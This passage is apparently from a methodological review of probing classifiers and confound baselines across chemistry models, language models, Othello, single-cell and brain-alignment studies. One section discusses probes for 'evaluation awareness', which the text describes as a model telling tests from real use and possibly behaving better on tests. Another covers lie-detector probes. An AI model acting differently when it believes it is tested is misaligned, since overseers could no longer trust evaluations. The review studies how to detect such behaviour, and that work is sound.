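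ΔR²(trained) − ΔR²(untrained) = R²(c, z trained) − R²(c, z untrained)

This difference measures how much training improves the prediction once size is known. It can be close to zero even if both networks have high residual scores.

### One untrained copy is a small sample

A S and colleagues acknowledge that using a single random initialisation is a limitation, but argue that a gap as small as 0.005 would not become significant with more. They also no longer have the trained network's weights, only the vectors it produced, so nobody can run new molecules through it.

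This seems right, but the size of the gap is still uncertain. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (Jeon, Cho and Suh, 2026) compared pretrained and untrained versions of networks that process brain recordings. Two untrained copies of the same network differed by 0.030 on average, and in one case by much more (AUROCs of 0.857 and 0.741). That case had test recordings from only four people, and Jeon and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each copy, so random starting weights probably matter less for SynFlowNet. Still, the results are stronger evidence that training made little difference to the probes than that it made none. The eleven targets aren't independent checks, because they all use the same random network.

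*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) turns the comparison into a formal test. (The title refers to a brain-scanning experiment in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead fish.) The researcher creates B untrained copies, probes each one, and calculates

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (B + 1)

With one untrained copy of the model, the smallest possible p-value is 0.5, so no result could count as evidence that training helped. With 100 copies, it is about 0.01. In a test of the language model BERT against 100 untrained copies, probes for whether a film review was positive beat random guessing at every layer, but the test could not distinguish the trained model from the untrained ones at any layer. For parts of speech, the trained model scored significantly higher than the untrained copies only in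 the middle layers.

### Random labels

An older control keeps the trained network but replaces the labels. A S and colleagues shuffled the labels among their molecules, and the probes fell to chance, with AUROCs of 0.49 to 0.52. They take this as evidence that the original scores do not come from memorisation, but a probe that memorised its entire training set would also score at chance, because memorising one molecule's shuffled label doesn't help predict another's. Shuffling can still catch mistakes, such as test labels leaking into the training data.

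*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduces a random-label test in which memorisation does help. Hewitt and Liang gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and used that label wherever the word appeared. Most words in the test sentences also occur in the training sentences, so a probe can succeed by recognising each word and recalling its label. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

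| Probe on the language model ELMo | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network is only 0.1 points more accurate than the linear probe on the real task but much better at memorising, so selectivity favours the linear probe. Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe is 0.6 points more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity may be easier to read from the first layer.

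*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task doesn't resemble language. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task always gives it the same label, so the best strategy is pure memorisation. Selectivity also depends on the representation as well as the probe. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), accuracy on the control task dropped substantially when the probes used a random model.

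Researchers adapt control baselines to the confound they need to rule out. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to separate successful from failed hidden states at different positions in a language model's reasoning. Success rates vary with position, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One of the paper's controls shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but breaks any other link between states and labels. All 50 probes scored higher than this control, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in another.

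A chemist could similarly shuffle a property among molecules with the same number of heavy atoms. The shuffled values keep their average for each size, so a probe can predict them only through size. If the property's average changes linearly with atom count, and a linear probe can read atom count from z, the score on the shuffled values will be close to the confound-only score. Subtracting the shuffled score from the raw score then gives approximately ΔR². Like ΔR², this difference controls for size but not for what a probe could already predict from an untrained network.

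### Floor, ceiling and headroom

Even a comparison with an untrained network doesn't show how much information the trained one missed. For that, Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, places each score between a floor and a ceiling. The researcher first declares some restricted information O, such as a molecule's atom count, and the full input I, which includes O. For a property y, the definitions are

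floor = 1 − E[Var(y | O)] / Var(y)

ceiling = 1 − E[Var(y | I)] / Var(y)

headroom = ceiling − floor

U = (score − floor) / headroom

Var(y | O) is the variance that remains in y among inputs with the same O. The floor is therefore the score of the best possible predictor, linear or not, that uses only the confounds. A probe can score below the floor, but with unlimited data no representation that a network computes from I, trained or untrained, can score above the ceiling. U is the share of the headroom that the probe recovers.

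For descriptors calculated from a molecule's structure, the ceiling is 1 if the input contains that structure. U is then the raw score minus the floor, divided by 1 minus the floor. For TPSA, Elabid and colleagues' scores give (0.806 − 0.379) / (1 − 0.379) = 0.69, almost exactly their measured residual score of 0.686. In such cases, U adds little to a residual score. The ceiling matters when the input does not determine the property, as with measured binding strengths that include experimental error.

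In the earlier worked example, y = 0.9c + 0.3u + noise, size alone scores 0.81. The noise accounts for 0.10 of the variance, so the ceiling is 0.90 and the headroom is 0.09. Garg also defines a conditional version of U, which gives the probe O as an extra input. This version equals ΔR² divided by the headroom.

| Representation z | Raw score | U | Conditional U | Partial R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
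| c | 0.81 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 0.09 | −8 | 1 | 0.47 |
| c and u, separately | 0.90 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| (c + u)/√2 | 0.72 | −1 | 1 | 0.47 |

The partial R² can't exceed 0.47 because its denominator includes the noise, which no representation can predict. The conditional U reaches 1 because its denominator includes only what the input can supply beyond size. Plain U is −8 for a representation that contains everything about u, because z loses score for not encoding size. Subtracting separate scores in conditional probing has the same problem. The conditional version is the better choice when the researcher already knows the confound.

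Both versions depend on what the researcher puts into O, just as a residual score depends on the choice of confounds. Garg recommends declaring O, I and the target before looking at the probe scores, and reporting several nested baselines when no single choice is obvious.

### Two ways for headroom to vanish

Garg writes the property as y = f(O, Z), where Z is a hidden variable that the network has to infer from the rest of the input, X. The headroom can then shrink in two ways.

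In the first, which Garg calls weak target sensitivity, y hardly depends on Z. If changing Z by one unit changes y by at most L(O), then

headroom ≤ E[L(O)² Var(Z | O)] / Var(y)

When L is small, even perfect knowledge of Z would hardly improve the prediction, so the floor is close to the ceiling. If O is a molecule's formula and Z is the arrangement of its atoms, molecular weight is the extreme case, because the formula determines it and knowing the arrangement can't improve the prediction at all.

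In the second, weak identification, y may depend strongly on Z but the input reveals little about it. If Z can change y by at most M in total, then

headroom ≤ M² MI(X; Z | O) / (2 Var(y))

where MI is the information, in natural-log units, that X provides about Z beyond O. Here the ceiling falls towards the floor. A dipole moment, for example, can depend on how a flexible molecule is folded, which a SMILES string doesn't specify. A network that reads only the string might get a low probe score because of its input rather than its representation.

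Like a residual score, U magnifies small errors when its denominator, the headroom, is small. With a headroom of 0.04, an error of 0.02 in the score changes U by 0.50. In one of the language-model cases, where the headroom was 0.02 to 0.08, Garg compares the probe scores directly with the floor instead of using U.

### A test with a known ceiling

Garg tested the method on a statistical task where both reference points can be calculated. In a meta-analysis, a researcher combines several studies of the same effect. Study i reports an estimate xᵢ and its sampling variance σᵢ², which reflects the study's limited sample. The true effects also differ between studies, with a variance τ² that nobody reports. The right weight for each study is

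wᵢ = 1 / (σᵢ² + τ²)

Garg trained transformers to predict the overall effect from the estimates and sampling variances of 32 studies. To weight the studies correctly, a network has to infer τ² from how much the estimates disagree. The probe's target was the logarithm of the sum of the weights. The sampling variances were in both O and I, and the estimates were only in I.

Garg then changed the data so that sampling variance made up most of the total variance (a median share of 71% instead of 31%). The results for the largest network, with 794,000 parameters, were:

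| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | 0.64 | 0.40 |
| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Headroom | 0.81 | 0.37 |
| U | 0.78 | 0.82 |

The probe recovers about the same share of the headroom as before, since the rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is smaller than the variation between training runs. The raw score falls by more than a third, which could be mistaken for damage to the representation, but the ceiling falls even more steeply. The headroom shrinks mostly because the ceiling drops by about 0.36, while the floor rises by only 0.08. Weak identification is therefore the main cause, since the noisier estimates contain less information about τ².

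With linear probes throughout, adding the representation to the sampling variances raised R² by 0.58 on the original data but only 0.31 on the shifted data. Partial R² also falls, from about 0.59 to 0.34. Both drops are misleading, because ΔR² and partial R² count variance that the input can't explain as if the network should have explained it. Dividing ΔR² by the headroom for linear predictors gives 0.95 in both cases.

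That figure of 0.95 also depends heavily on the ceiling. The best linear predictor that Garg fitted to the full input reached only 0.63 on the original data, while the exact ceiling is 0.82. U is 0.95 for a linear probe measured against the lower ceiling, but 0.78 for the most accurate probe measured against the exact one. A linear probe can even exceed a ceiling estimated with linear predictors, because the network may already have calculated nonlinear functions of its input.

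U can also stay stable while the network's performance gets worse. The network's squared error rose twelvefold, and its error went from 1.03 to 2.08 times that of an ideal predictor that knows τ². Some of the increase in this ratio is unavoidable because the network has to infer τ² from noisier data, but the network may also use the information in its representation less effectively.

### Orbital energies and four baselines

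Garg applied the same method to TabPFN, a transformer pretrained to make predictions from tables of data. Each of five runs used 30,000 molecules from a database of calculated quantum-chemical properties. Garg fine-tuned the network to predict the HOMO-LUMO gap, then probed it separately for the HOMO and LUMO energies, neither of which was a training target by itself.

The full input combined physical and chemical properties with a description of which elements occur at which distances from each other. Predictors fitted to all of it gave estimated ceilings of 0.628 for the HOMO and 0.693 for the LUMO. The probes of the network scored 0.555 and 0.660. Against these fixed scores, Garg compared four baselines, each of which adds to the one before:

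| Baseline | HOMO floor | HOMO U | LUMO floor | LUMO U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Element counts and charge | 0.378 | 0.710 | 0.458 | 0.855 |
| Plus three rotational constants (overall size and shape) | 0.381 | 0.705 | 0.460 | 0.857 |
| Plus dipole moment | 0.383 | 0.703 | 0.457 | 0.856 |
| Plus polarisability, electronic extent and heat capacity | 0.391 | 0.693 | 0.504 | 0.820 |

With the richest baseline, the floor is 70% of the probe's score for the HOMO and 76% for the LUMO. The probes still recover 69% of the estimated headroom for the HOMO and 82% for the LUMO. U falls by 0.017 for the HOMO and 0.035 for the LUMO between the first baseline and the last. Both drops are smaller than U's variation between runs, and Garg calls the interpretation stable.

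The four baselines are a weaker check than they appear, because the first three floors are almost identical. Overall shape and dipole moment add hardly anything to element counts for these energies. The richest baseline does make a difference for the LUMO, where the probe's lead over the floor shrinks from 0.202 to 0.156, or by almost a quarter. U hides most of this change because the probe is so close to the estimated ceiling. Rearranging its definition gives

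1 − U = (ceiling − score) / headroom

For the LUMO, the probe falls 0.033 short of the ceiling. Reducing the headroom from 0.236 to 0.190 therefore raises the share of headroom the probe misses only from about 14% to 18%.

The estimated ceiling is the bigger uncertainty. The energies are calculated from the atoms' positions, so the ceiling would be essentially 1 if the input described those positions completely. The input in this study summarises the distances between atoms, which loses some information, but its true ceiling could still be well above the estimates of 0.628 and 0.693. Those estimates reflect only how well the chosen predictors did with the available training molecules. If the true ceiling were 0.90 for both energies, U with the richest baseline would be 0.32 for the HOMO and 0.39 for the LUMO. The network would then recover about a third of the available information, instead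 of most of it. The choice of baseline would also matter more, since U for the LUMO would fall from 0.46 with the first baseline to 0.39 with the last.

The chemistry test also has no comparison with TabPFN before fine-tuning. The network receives the full set of chemical properties and a compressed version of the distances as input, so random or merely pretrained weights might pass on much of the same information. Garg notes that both energies are readable even though fine-tuning targeted only their difference. The SynFlowNet results are a reason not to credit fine-tuning for this until someone has probed the network before fine-tuning.

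## Does the same problem arise outside chemistry?

Other fields have confounds comparable to molecular size. In language models the confound is the wording of the input, in single-cell models it is the number of RNA molecules counted in each cell, and in brain recordings it is the position of a word and the rate at which words arrive. Adjusting for these confounds has overturned some well-known conclusions but not others.

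### What the wording of the input already predicts

Garg re-examined four published claims about language models by measuring how well simple features of the input predict the probed property without a language model. For names and sentences, these features are counts of n-grams, which are short runs of letters or words. Garg trained the predictors only on the published probe's training examples.

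The letters of a name are the language model's entire input, whereas an atom count omits most of a molecule. A baseline built on those letters can learn that places with names ending in "-abad" tend to be in southern or central Asia, but it lacks the knowledge to locate Lagos. The headroom above this baseline is therefore what the model adds from its training or its own calculations. Garg sets the ceiling to 1 for names and sentences, which can only lower the share of the headroom that a successful probe appears to recover. A better text baseline would lower that share further.

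The first claim comes from Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), who reported that Llama-2, an open-weight language model from Meta, represents where places are and when events happened. Their linear probes predict coordinates or dates from the model's activations at the end of a name. The table gives R² for the 7- and 70-billion-parameter versions.

| Target | Spelling alone | Probe, 7B | Probe, 70B | Share of headroom, 7B | Share of headroom, 70B |
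|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | −0.17 | 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.58 |
| Entertainment titles | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.75 | 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.54 |

The claim still holds for the world and the United States, where the probes explain most of the variation that spelling does not. This doesn't show that the model has a map, because a probe that detected only a place's country and predicted that country's centre would also do better than spelling.

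For New York City, Gurnee and Tegmark suggested that larger models may form a map of the city, because the largest model scored best. Its score of 0.36 is within the 95% interval for the spelling baseline, 0.29 to 0.37. Many of these names contain a borough or a number, and a larger model may simply make better use of such cues. Gurnee and Tegmark's own test also suggests this, since their probes did only slightly better than chance on boroughs left out of the training data. The smaller model scored below the baseline, but as with conditional probing, only a probe given both the n-grams and the activations could show whether the activations add anything.

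### Two ways to describe an Othello board

In the board game Othello, a player who places a disc flips any line of the opponent's discs caught between the new disc and another of their own. Li and colleagues (2022) trained a network only on sequences of moves and reported that its activations represent the board. Garg's baseline records which player placed each disc and how long ago, but does not compute the flips. The moves fully determine the board, so the ceiling is exactly 1.

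| How the probe labels each square | Baseline accuracy | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black, white or empty | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.89 |
| Mine, theirs or empty | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.98 |

A linear probe does worse than the baseline when the labels are black and white. It recovers 92% of the headroom when the labels are relative to the player about to move, a coding that Nanda and colleagues introduced in 2023. Adding the activations to the baseline's features doesn't improve a linear probe's accuracy on the black and white labels, but raises it by 0.18 on the player-relative labels.

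The two codings contain almost the same information. Let m be +1 for a disc that belongs to the player about to move and −1 for an opponent's disc, and let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. A disc's colour is then

colour = m × t

with +1 for black. If z contains m and t as separate coordinates, their product is nearly uncorrelated with both, so a linear probe can't recover it, although a flexible one can. The failure with black and white labels is therefore about the form of the information. Garg's nonlinear probe recovers only 45% of the headroom for those labels, but it had fewer training positions than the original. Li and colleagues reported accuracies of up to 0.98, which would be about 90%. Their linear probes reached 0.76 to 0.79, still below the baseline.

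The result also depends on how much information the baseline uses. The linear black-and-white probe recovers 33% of the headroom over a baseline that uses only the move number and the square's position, but −30% over one that uses the full record of placements.

### True statements and user profiles

Marks and Tegmark (2023) reported that a direction in a language model's activations separates true statements from false ones. On most of their datasets, including one about cities, n-grams predict truth about as well as a coin toss. On two datasets that compare numbers, n-grams reach accuracies of 0.99 and 0.97, because a sentence like "Ninety is larger than fifty" is usually true when its first number is high. High probe scores within those two datasets are therefore weak evidence that the model encodes anything beyond wording.

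Transfer between datasets is a better test, because cues from one rarely work in another.

| Training statements | Test statements | N-grams | Probe, 13B | Probe, 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | Spanish–English translations | 0.49 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Cities and negated cities | Negated translations | 0.50 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| "Larger than" only | "Smaller than" | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.55 |
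| Cities only | Negated cities | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.37 |

The first two rows support the claim strongly. In the third, every wording cue reverses, and the smaller model's probe is wrong almost as often as the n-grams. That probe seems to have learned whether the first number is bigger, which no longer indicates truth when the sentence says "smaller". The probes that transfer well were trained on both a type of statement and its opposite, which removes the correlation between wording and truth before the probe is fitted.

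The fourth claim is that Llama-2-Chat builds an internal profile of its user. Chen and colleagues (2024) trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations, with accuracies of 0.94 to 0.98. Classifiers trained on n-grams of the conversations reach 0.92 to 0.98, and each probe's accuracy falls within the corresponding 95% interval. Language models wrote the conversations while playing users with a given attribute, so the text contains clues to that attribute by design. When the n-gram classifier was trained on conversations written by one language model and tested on those written by another, its accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so the clues lie partly in the writing style of the model that generated the text. These scores can neither establish nor rule out an internal user profile. Settling the question would require conversations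 in which users don't reveal these attributes.

### Format as a confound for evaluation awareness

"Evaluation awareness" is a language model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use. It matters for safety because a model that recognises tests might behave better on them than elsewhere. Researchers often look for it by training a probe to separate benchmark questions from users' chats, but the two also differ in format, not just purpose.

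Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, varied the two separately. The benchmark questions had a median length of 248 characters, against 113 for the chats, so Devbunova first selected chats that matched the questions in length. Another language model then rewrote users' requests as benchmark-style questions. The table gives the share of prompts that a linear probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classified as evaluation.

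| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Conversational evaluation | Users' chats | Chats rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and chats | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's predictions follow format almost perfectly. When chats were rewritten in an academic tone but without the benchmark layout, the probe still classified nearly all of them as ordinary use, so formality doesn't explain its predictions. Matching length had removed one confound but left a much stronger one, format.

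It is less clear that 94.5% is an error rate. A request rewritten as a multiple-choice question looks like a test question unless you know where it came from, and the model has no information about its origin. Format may be part of what makes a prompt look like an evaluation, much as atom count is part of molecular weight.

Devbunova concludes that the second probe learned the underlying concept, but the data don't establish this because the evaluation prompts and the ordinary ones still come from different sources. Both groups of ordinary prompts come from the same collection of chats, while the conversational evaluation prompts are opening lines from a dialogue test called MuTual and are shorter than the chats. A probe could therefore separate evaluation from ordinary use by recognising where a prompt came from. The second probe classified none of the prompts from two safety benchmarks,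 AdvBench and HarmBench, as evaluation. This result would be expected if the probe had learned to recognise particular datasets, although a harmful request could also look like one from a real user.

Another approach is to keep the task fixed and change only the words around it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic, with one prompt in each pair framed as a test and the other as ordinary use. This is a sounder way to build the probe, but the paper still evaluates it on datasets as different as users' chats and school mathematics problems.

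Matching also leaves open which words to use in the framing. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (2026) pairs each of several test framings with each of several ordinary ones, keeping the task text identical. Depending on the framing, larger models appear either more or less aware of evaluation, which reproduces two contradictory published results. A direction built to carry no information about evaluation still recovers much of each published score, because a prompt's surface form largely predicts whether it is a test.

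Probes for lying have a similar weakness. Developers often train them on responses to honest and deceptive instructions, so the instruction is a confound. In one control from *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), the responses state nothing that could be true or false, yet the probes still separate the two instructions. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) compares eight earlier linear probes and identifies the make-up of their training data as the biggest difference between them.

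### Sequencing depth in single-cell models

Single-cell RNA sequencing counts how many RNA molecules from each gene turn up in each cell. The number of molecules it captures, the sequencing depth, varies from cell to cell for technical reasons. In Garg's model, a gene's count divided by its depth d has variance

λ(1/d + b)

where λ is the gene's average expression, 1/d comes from counting noise, and b, the overdispersion, measures real differences between cells. The probe's target combines the two sources over all cells:

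T = log Σᵢ 1 / (1/dᵢ + b)

The definition of this target includes depth, so part of the target is predictable without any biology. Garg asked how much more a probe could predict from scGPT, a transformer pretrained on single-cell data.

| Dataset | Depth alone | Ceiling | scGPT, raw score | Raw score minus depth alone | Share of headroom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10k human | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.21 | 0.57 |
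| 20k donors | 0.13 | 0.97 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 40k lung | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.38 | 0.47 |
| 40k breast | 0.15 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.28 |

Raw scores and shares of headroom rank the datasets in the same order, but the gaps between them differ. The first two datasets are 0.24 apart on the raw score but only 0.05 apart on the share, which is close to the variation between runs. Subtracting the depth-only score moves the first dataset to third, because depth alone explains most of what can be explained in that dataset.

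Garg concludes that scGPT encodes overdispersion only partially. The setup may understate how much scGPT encodes, because its probes received a version compressed to 64 numbers while the ceiling used every feature. If the ceiling was underestimated, the comparison would instead overstate it. Because the true overdispersion is unknown, Garg estimated it from half the cells and used the other half for everything else, so that the ceiling and its target came from different cells.

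"Depth" here also mixes technical and biological effects. Garg calculates it as the cell's total count multiplied by the gene's share of all counts, and that share reflects how active the gene is. Some of the 0.60 in the first dataset may therefore come from biology.

### Removing linguistic features before predicting brain activity

Studies that compare language models with brains still use the representation z as the input, but the target is a brain recording from someone reading or listening to the same words the model processes. Brain alignment, or the brain score, is how well a linear regression on z predicts the recording.

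Oota, Gupta and Toneva (2022), in *Joint processing of linguistic properties in brains and language models*, used functional MRI recordings of 18 people listening to the same story. Functional MRI tracks blood oxygen across small volumes of the brain called voxels, here with one scan every 1.5 seconds. The researchers regressed one linguistic property at a time out of the language model BERT's vectors for the story's 8,267 words, which is the representation-only procedure. They checked the removal with probes. The probe accuracies below are averages over BERT's 12 layers.

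| Property removed | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence length | 71.8% | 45.3% |
| Depth of the sentence's syntax tree | 76.8% | 41.8% |
| Top-level phrases | 78.7% | 46.3% |
| Tense | 87.7% | 46.4% |
| Number of the subject | 94.2% | 51.8% |
| Number of the object | 94.3% | 50.2% |

Removing any of the six properties significantly lowered brain alignment in every layer. Oota and colleagues take each drop as evidence that the removed property contributes to the alignment. Their finding is the amount of alignment lost, whereas a chemist would subtract molecular size to discount a score.

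As a control, they removed randomly chosen labels, which had no significant effect. This shows that the subtraction alone does little harm, but the random labels change faster than real properties such as tense. Every word in a sentence has the same tense label, whereas the random labels change with every word and largely average out within a scan. Giving each sentence one random label would be a fairer test of whether removing any slowly changing signal lowers the score.

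Oota and colleagues acknowledge that the subtraction also removes anything correlated with the property. A drop in alignment after removing sentence length could come from pauses or from the difficulty of long sentences. Substantial alignment remained after they removed all six properties together, so the properties explain only part of it.

They also asked which property explains why BERT's middle layers align best. Across layers, the drop in probe accuracy correlates with the drop in alignment at 0.45 for top-level phrases and 0.44 for tree depth, compared with 0.22 to 0.26 for the other properties. They conclude that syntax matters most. With only 12 layers, a single correlation of 0.45 could easily arise by chance, so this ranking is much less certain than the drops themselves.

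### Position, word rate and the dispute over brain scores

Schrimpf and colleagues (2021) compared 43 models on three brain datasets and reported that models better at predicting the next word also predict brain responses better. They took this as evidence that the brain processes language by prediction. Hadidi, Feghhi and colleagues (2026) re-examined the study in *Spurious alignment between large language models and brains* and found two problems.

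The first is how the study split its data. Brain signals change slowly, so neighbouring samples look alike. If samples are shuffled into training and test sets, a model can score well by giving neighbouring samples similar vectors. Hadidi and colleagues built a baseline that does this using no information about language. With shuffled splits, it matched or beat GPT2-XL, the best model in the original study. When they held out whole passages instead, the baseline scored zero by construction, and the language models' scores were no longer related to how well they predicted the next word.

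The second problem remains with proper splits. A baseline of position and word rate does surprisingly well. For the dataset of written passages, Hadidi and colleagues added GloVe, a set of word vectors that ignore context. They then calculated how much of GPT2-XL's score the baseline covers:

share covered = 1 − ΔR² / R²(z)

| Dataset | People | Share of GPT2-XL's score covered | Where GPT2-XL adds significantly |
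|---|---|---|---|
| Written passages (functional MRI) | 10 | Over 85% | 3.4% of voxels |
| Written sentences (electrodes on the brain) | 5 | Over 80% | 4.7% of electrodes |
| Spoken stories (functional MRI) | 5 | Nearly 100% | No regions |

For an untrained GPT2-XL, position and word rate alone account for more than 98% on all three. Earlier work had taken the high scores of untrained transformers as a sign that their architecture resembles the brain. An untrained copy is a useful control, but its score also needs a confound baseline.

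The share covered can understate what a representation adds, because it divides the gain by the raw score instead of by the variance the baseline leaves unexplained. For the crystal volumes from earlier, the same formula gives 96%, although the representation explained about half of the remaining variance. Much of the remaining variance in a brain scan is noise, so even a small gain could be a sizeable part of the remaining variance that can be explained.

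What counts as a confound is also open to dispute. In the dataset of written sentences, activity at many electrodes rises from word to word as the reader builds up the meaning. Hadidi and colleagues say it is unclear whether the position variable captures this kind of linguistic content, position itself, or both. Subtracting its effect may therefore remove some of the language processing under study, which is again over-adjustment. GloVe likewise represents word meaning, which is a confound only if the question is about context.

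Nastase (2025), in *Open reviews*, reviewed a preprint of this work and called its methodological criticisms unequivocally correct, but warned against generalising them because the datasets are small and unusual and the analysis covers only voxels chosen for responding more to sentences than to nonwords. The link with next-word prediction has also appeared in other studies, including one with 100 people in functional MRI and 95 in magnetoencephalography, which records the brain's magnetic fields. Many studies have controlled for word rate since at least 2016.

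The preprint, *Illusions of Alignment Between Large Language Models and Brains*, attributed theoretically interesting connections on these datasets "largely" to fragile methods and overlooked confounds. The published version claims only that some apparent alignment arose this way, and it limits its conclusions to the three datasets. Only one of the 28 studies that Hadidi and colleagues reviewed on other datasets used shuffled splits.

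Newer work supports that narrower reading. *Heterogeneous Neural Predictivity from Language Models During Naturalistic Comprehension* (2026) still finds substantial predictive information in language models on three other collections of recordings, with 8 to 11 participants each. *Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (2026) plants an artificial signal in simulated data to confirm that its strict controls would not remove a real one. Other fields could borrow this check, because without it a score of zero after adjustment might only mean that the adjustment removes everything.

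### Exact confounds, known ceilings and interventions

Software can count atoms, letters and word positions without error, so measurement error is a smaller problem in all these fields than in psychology. It is harder to know what to count. A chemist can list every element in a molecule, but there is no complete list of the features that make up a prompt's format, style and topic. After matching length, Devbunova found that format was also a confound, and matching format may reveal another.

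The ceiling on a probe's score differs more sharply between fields. It is exactly 1 for chemical descriptors and Othello boards, but can only be estimated for scGPT. Brain researchers usually estimate a noise ceiling from how consistent responses are when a stimulus is repeated, because even a perfect model of the stimulus can't predict the variation between repeats. A brain score of 0.1 might therefore be poor or close to the maximum, depending on the noise ceiling.

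Interventions are easiest in language models, where researchers can rewrite a prompt or change an activation and run the model again. With single-cell data, researchers can discard counts to imitate shallower sequencing, but they can't recover molecules that were never captured. In brain studies, experimenters can choose the stimulus, but they can't edit a volunteer's brain in the way they can edit a model's activations.

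In an experiment that Garg reanalysed, a device bumped an animal's arm while electrodes recorded from a brain area that senses limb movement. The arm's position, speed and force before the bump predicted at most 11% of the variance in the force that followed, because the experimenters had imposed the bump. The recordings predicted 75% in one direction and 57% in the other. Adjusting for the arm's earlier state barely changes those two figures, since imposing the bump had already removed most of the confound.

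Researchers can also alter the model itself. *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (2026) trains language models to predict brain recordings badly while trying to preserve their ability to model language. These models did worse on linguistic tasks than control models trained to keep their brain alignment. This result is more direct evidence than any brain score that alignment and linguistic ability are connected, though the training may have damaged something else that both depend on.
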